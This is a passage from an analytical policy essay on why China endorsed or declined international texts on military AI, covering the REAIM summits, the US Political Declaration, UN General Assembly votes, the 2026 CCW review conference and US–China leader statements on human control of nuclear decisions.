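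Depp answered that treaty talks had already stalled, largely because of the United States, Russia and China, and that voluntary norms could keep up with the technology and later serve as a blueprint for a treaty. Austria's record supports the claim that a state can pursue both voluntary norms and a treaty. It proposed negotiations on a binding instrument with Brazil and Chile in 2018, and helped chair the Declaration's working groups in 2024. But Depp's first point makes US policy harder to defend, since the US was one of the states holding up the treaty.

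Defenders also argue that practical measures drawn from Pentagon experience achieve more than broad principles. The organisers of an October 2024 UN side event advertised the ten measures as "concrete" in the UN Web TV listing for *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Mallory Stewart, the State Department official responsible for arms control, told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon's long experience had been "invaluable". The argument has some merit, because a defence ministry that endorsed the Declaration could copy the Pentagon's two-stage review, whereas one that followed the 2021 paper would first have to work out how much human-machine interaction was "necessary".

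Depp, by contrast, praised the Declaration's measures for being mostly broad, which he wrote made it easy for many countries to agree to them. Both descriptions are partly right. The measures specify what a ministry should do, such as testing and training, but not how well it must do it. The working groups were supposed to supply that detail, but they lost their US leadership before other states had much chance to benefit.

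### Why China stayed out

Analysts cited in Amber Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* thought China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options. China's endorsement of the call to action in The Hague fits this view. But the Declaration would have limited China's options very little, because it bans no weapons and leaves most judgments to each state. Disclosure may have been the greater burden. The United States had already published most of the relevant policies, so it gave up almost nothing by promising to release information. For the PLA, publishing even a modest account of its reviews and testing would have been a real change.

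Chinese explanations put more weight on who writes the rules. Zhu and Su, the Tsinghua researchers, attribute America's early military rules to its head start and its talk of "responsible AI" to a search for prestige. This reasoning could easily lead to the objection that a text built on Pentagon practice would turn an early American lead into an international standard. The drafting history gives that objection some support, since the first version was entirely American and the later changes came from negotiation with states willing to sign. Officials who introduced the Declaration as a contrast with China also gave Beijing little encouragement to join.

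In Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, a Chinese analyst named Jin discusses the 2026 REAIM document, which neither China nor the United States endorsed. Jin argues that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it without "unreasonable rules". Wang's analysts also say that China wants freedom of action, and differ from Jin mainly over whether a country that started behind is entitled to it. Jin adds that states fear their rivals will break rules that nobody can verify. That objection is stronger against a treaty than against the Declaration, because endorsers of the Declaration give up so little that a cheating rival would gain hardly any advantage.

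American authorship and the promise to release information are the more likely reasons China has not endorsed the Political Declaration. China has objected to language on nuclear weapons elsewhere, but that is a weaker explanation here because the November text contained none. China's preference for UN forums is also a weaker explanation, since China endorsed the call to action from the REAIM summit, which was held outside the UN.

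## How China's conduct at REAIM and the UN tests the readings

At the REAIM summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started, China could endorse texts on military AI that Washington had not written. Each summit produces a non-binding outcome document for governments to endorse. China endorsed the 2023 document but not those of 2024 and 2026.

### The Hague, 2023

The Call to Action from the first summit, REAIM (2023), has 25 paragraphs and asks for very little. Governments that endorsed it recognised that military AI brings opportunities and risks, promised to work to keep humans "responsible and accountable" for decisions, and invited states to write national strategies. They warned against premature adoption, as China had in 2021, but added that a military could also suffer by adopting AI too late. The text does not use the word "weapon" or mention humanitarian law by name.

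China and the United States both endorsed the call to action from the 2023 REAIM summit. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) counts 57 endorsing states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* (2023) puts the number above 60.

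China's representative, Tan Jian, promoted Beijing's own proposals at the summit. Tan cited both position papers, opposed seeking "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI", and urged countries to work through the UN, according to *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023) by CGTN, China's state broadcaster.

The endorsement gives the norm-building reading a little support, because other governments had drafted the text. But China gave nothing up by endorsing it, since its 2021 paper already had a stricter requirement for human control. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, complained to reporters that the statement let states develop military AI "in any way they see fit". A government that wanted only good publicity, or only freedom of action, would have endorsed it just as readily.

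### Seoul, 2024

Ninety-six governments sent representatives to the second summit, in September 2024. Sixty-one states supported its Blueprint for Action, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The United States was one of them. China took part but did not sign, as AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. India and Israel also attended but did not sign.

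Lee (2024), in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, described the Blueprint's guidelines as more practical than the previous year's. RSIS (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, also treats the Blueprint as an improvement. The full text, reproduced in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), covers AI-enabled weapons, legal reviews, testing and human judgement over the use of force. Much of it resembles what China requested in 2021. Endorsers recognised the risks of an arms race, miscalculation and escalation, agreed that responsibility can never pass to machines, and promised help for developing countries.

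Three additions would have been harder for China to accept:

- **Nuclear weapons.** Endorsers called for human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The wording is almost identical to the measure that US officials had deleted from the Political Declaration the year before.
- **The Political Declaration itself.** Endorsers acknowledged it by name, in a list that also included the GGE and other UN discussions.
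- **Access to technology.** Endorsers wanted "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors". They added that such measures should not undermine fair access to civilian AI. A government under US export controls could still read this as approval of them, and China's delegate at the UN complained about such controls again that autumn.

Outside observers explained China's refusal in several ways. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) linked it to the nuclear clause, noting that the White House had already said China refused to promise to keep nuclear decisions in human hands. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) reported a suspicion that China wanted to integrate AI into its military as fast as possible, while US restrictions were limiting its supply of advanced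 chips. The foundation also thought China preferred UN-led frameworks to agreements it considered Western-dominated. At the ministerial meeting in Seoul, China had pointed to its own Global Initiative for AI Governance of October 2023.

Military competition alone is a weak explanation for China's decision not to endorse the Blueprint, because the text would hardly have slowed the PLA down. Endorsers stressed that responsible AI should not hamper research, development or experimentation. A general dislike of texts that China did not shape does not sufficiently explain the decision either, since China had endorsed one in The Hague. Western authorship is a more plausible explanation when combined with the Blueprint's contents, which included American wording on nuclear weapons and a reference to an American initiative.

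China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint at the Seoul summit counts against the norm-building reading, though a defender can fairly reply that a state must accept or reject the whole document, including any clauses it objects to. The refusal does not fit the signalling reading very well either, because it let the United States appear to be the more responsible power. Strategic ambiguity fits better, since China had accepted a general text and turned down a more detailed one. Still, the Blueprint left so much to each state's judgement that China could have endorsed it and kept its position vague.

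### What the Biden–Xi statement did to the nuclear explanation

On 16 November 2024, about ten weeks after the Seoul summit, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. China therefore had no lasting objection to the principle, and the White House's earlier complaint no longer applied.

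A narrower version of the nuclear explanation is still plausible. The leaders' Lima statement covered the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the Blueprint also covered the actions that inform that decision. A system in which software analyses satellite images, classifies a launch as hostile and warns a human leader, who alone can order a response, would satisfy the Lima statement. It may not satisfy the Blueprint if no person was involved in producing the warning. China may have wanted to keep that option, or it may have preferred to make the concession directly to Washington, as an equal, rather than at a REAIM summit.

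The Lima statement is better evidence for the norm-building reading than anything China did at REAIM. Xi heads the commission that commands the PLA, so the doubt about whether the foreign ministry can commit the armed forces does not apply. The statement also covers a specific class of weapons that China has, nuclear weapons. However, it includes no means of verification, and it probably required no change in Chinese plans, since few governments would want software to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

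### A Coruña, 2026

The third summit took place in Spain on 4 and 5 February 2026, with 85 states attending. Neither China nor the United States endorsed its outcome document, Pathways to Action. Counts of the endorsing states differ because governments kept joining. Jin Liang of Beijing Daily, as summarised by Geopolitechs, gave 35 at the close. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40 on 26 February. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), which is undated but presumably later, lists 45, including Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state and close partner of China.

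The official text, REAIM (2026), makes it possible to check the explanations for Seoul, because two of the likely obstacles had gone.

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control of actions that inform or execute a decision | Nothing |
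| US Political Declaration | Not named | Named | Not named |
| Human role | Responsibility, accountability and oversight | "Appropriate" involvement, including measures on control over force | AI should support human judgement; involvement depends on context |
| Practical steps | Exchange good practices, write national strategies | Discuss testing and oversight, develop legal reviews | Conduct legal reviews, keep audit trails, report incidents, share policy information |

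China stayed out anyway. A defender of the nuclear explanation could say that Pathways describes itself as building on the Blueprint and putting its principles into operation, so endorsing Pathways might imply accepting the Blueprint. That seems a weak reason to refuse a non-binding text with no nuclear clause.

Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, mostly restated the familiar principles. According to the foreign ministry's account, Li asked countries to give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage" and keep relevant weapons under human control. Li also said that China would avoid an AI arms race and maintain "policy transparency".

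Jin's article gives a fuller explanation, although Beijing Daily is a Party newspaper and Jin was not speaking for the government. Jin argued that principles such as "responsible use" were too vague and that some provisions might contain ideological bias. Jin also argued that the document did nothing to offset the advantages of early adopters of military AI and could entrench Western technological dominance. Jin added that technology changes faster than rules, so neither Beijing nor Washington saw much value in signing an incomplete document.

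The complaint about vagueness is hard to reconcile with China's record, because Pathways is considerably more specific than the 2021 paper and China had endorsed the much vaguer Call to Action. Jin's other argument, that China needs room to develop its weapons, is an objection to constraint rather than vagueness. The point about early adopters is more consistent with what Chinese writers have said elsewhere. Jin accused the United States of protecting its lead and preserving "strategic ambiguity" about autonomous weapons, the same charge that Western analysts make against China.

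RSIS blamed the wider political climate. The summit had been postponed from the second half of 2025, relations between Washington and Beijing had worsened, and the United States was quarrelling with Europe over Greenland, Ukraine and technology regulation. RSIS also found that the drafters had left out three of the five main recommendations from REAIM's own expert commission, including a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. It thought nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on their arsenals.

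China's conduct at A Coruña supports the signalling reading. Li promised transparency at the summit, but China declined to endorse its document, which invited governments to share "appropriate information" on their policies and legal reviews where consistent with national security. The United States also refused, which limited the damage to China's image because Beijing no longer stood alone against Washington. The ambiguity reading fits at least as well, since the document's practical steps would have made it easier to see how the PLA interprets human control. Defenders of China can argue that the text's flexible wording on human involvement fell short of China's own proposals, but that would be a better reason to ask for stronger language than to refuse to support the practices in the text.

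### The votes in the General Assembly

China says it prefers the UN, so its conduct there matters more than its conduct at REAIM. The two are unusually easy to compare because the Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, also sponsored the General Assembly's two resolutions on military AI. For this reason, RSIS rejects the idea that the UN process competed with REAIM.

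| Resolution | Subject | For, against, abstaining | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239 (December 2024) | Military AI | 159–2–5 | Very probably for | For |
| 80/58 (December 2025) | Military AI, with talks in Geneva | 167–5–5 | Very probably for | Against |
| 80/57 (December 2025) | Lethal autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against |
| 80/23 (December 2025) | AI in nuclear command systems | 118–9–44 | Abstained | Against |

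The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) gives the tally for resolution 79/239. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* (2024) lists every state that opposed the draft or abstained in the earlier committee vote. China is not among them, and its delegate spoke at that meeting. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives the 2025 figures. China is again not among the states that opposed resolution 80/58 or abstained on it, though it voted on other texts the same day.

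China's support for these two resolutions shows that it would back a Dutch and South Korean initiative in a forum it liked. This is moderately good evidence that its preference for the UN is real. But the resolutions called for little beyond discussion. The first led to written comments, mainly on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons, and the second led to informal exchanges in Geneva.

The United States moved in the other direction, supporting the 2024 resolution but opposing its successor. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that US diplomats said the later resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI. China could appear cooperative beside the United States merely by voting for more talks. This is convenient for a government seeking credit, but it does not prove that credit was all China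 wanted.

Resolution 80/57 was a harder test. In it, the General Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the GGE's elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". China abstained, although it prefers the CCW to other forums for this subject. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, China and 14 other states had also abstained on the December 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. That resolution created a separate forum for discussion, so China might have objected to taking work away from the CCW. A year later, only seven states abstained on Resolution 80/57, including China but no longer India or Ukraine.

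The abstention favours the ambiguity reading. It let China avoid both opposing a resolution that most developing countries supported and encouraging negotiations that might restrict its weapons. The abstention is also compatible with the norm-building reading, since China makes agreement on definitions and scope a condition for a treaty. But the resolution only pointed towards negotiations, without starting them or settling the scope of a ban in advance.

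China must have abstained on resolution 80/23. The record lists the nine opponents but not the 44 states that abstained; China was not among the nine, and RSIS found that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI, which goes well beyond human control over the decision to use a nuclear weapon. China had accepted that narrower principle in Lima but withheld support from broader language in Seoul and at the UN, so the scope of the commitment explains its position better than hostility to the principle does.

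Britain and the United States had endorsed the nuclear clause in Seoul, yet both voted against resolution 80/23. Like their votes, China's abstention shows how cautious nuclear powers become when other states propose to supervise their command systems. This makes it hard to treat the abstention as a sign that China is especially insincere.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 and gave the GGE until 2028 to finish its text, but did not decide whether the text should be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the diluted agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the effort to set rules had stalled.

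The CCW decides by consensus, so China did not block the decision. That is weak evidence of support, because a state that wanted treaty negotiations and one that wanted to delay them could both have accepted two more years of drafting. Still, the outcome closely matches China's established position. The talks stay in its preferred forum, the experts continue working on the definitions it considers necessary, and China has no new obligations.

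American and Russian resistance to negotiations also lets China express support for an eventual treaty without having to decide whether it would accept one that limited the PLA. China's conduct at the conference is therefore consistent with all three readings. Chinese support for an early start to negotiations, or for a ban that did not require a weapon to meet all five of China's criteria, would have favoured the norm-building reading.

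### The Trump–Xi understanding

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported China's more general account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

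If China confirmed Bessent's version, the understanding would extend well beyond the Lima statement, to decisions about conventional weapons. But "involved" is a loose word that would cover an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute, even without time to examine any of them. So far, the understanding is one government's description of a private conversation, and it deserves less weight than the sentence both governments published in 2024. Its absence from the written record doesn't count specifically against China, because Washington didn't put it in writing either.
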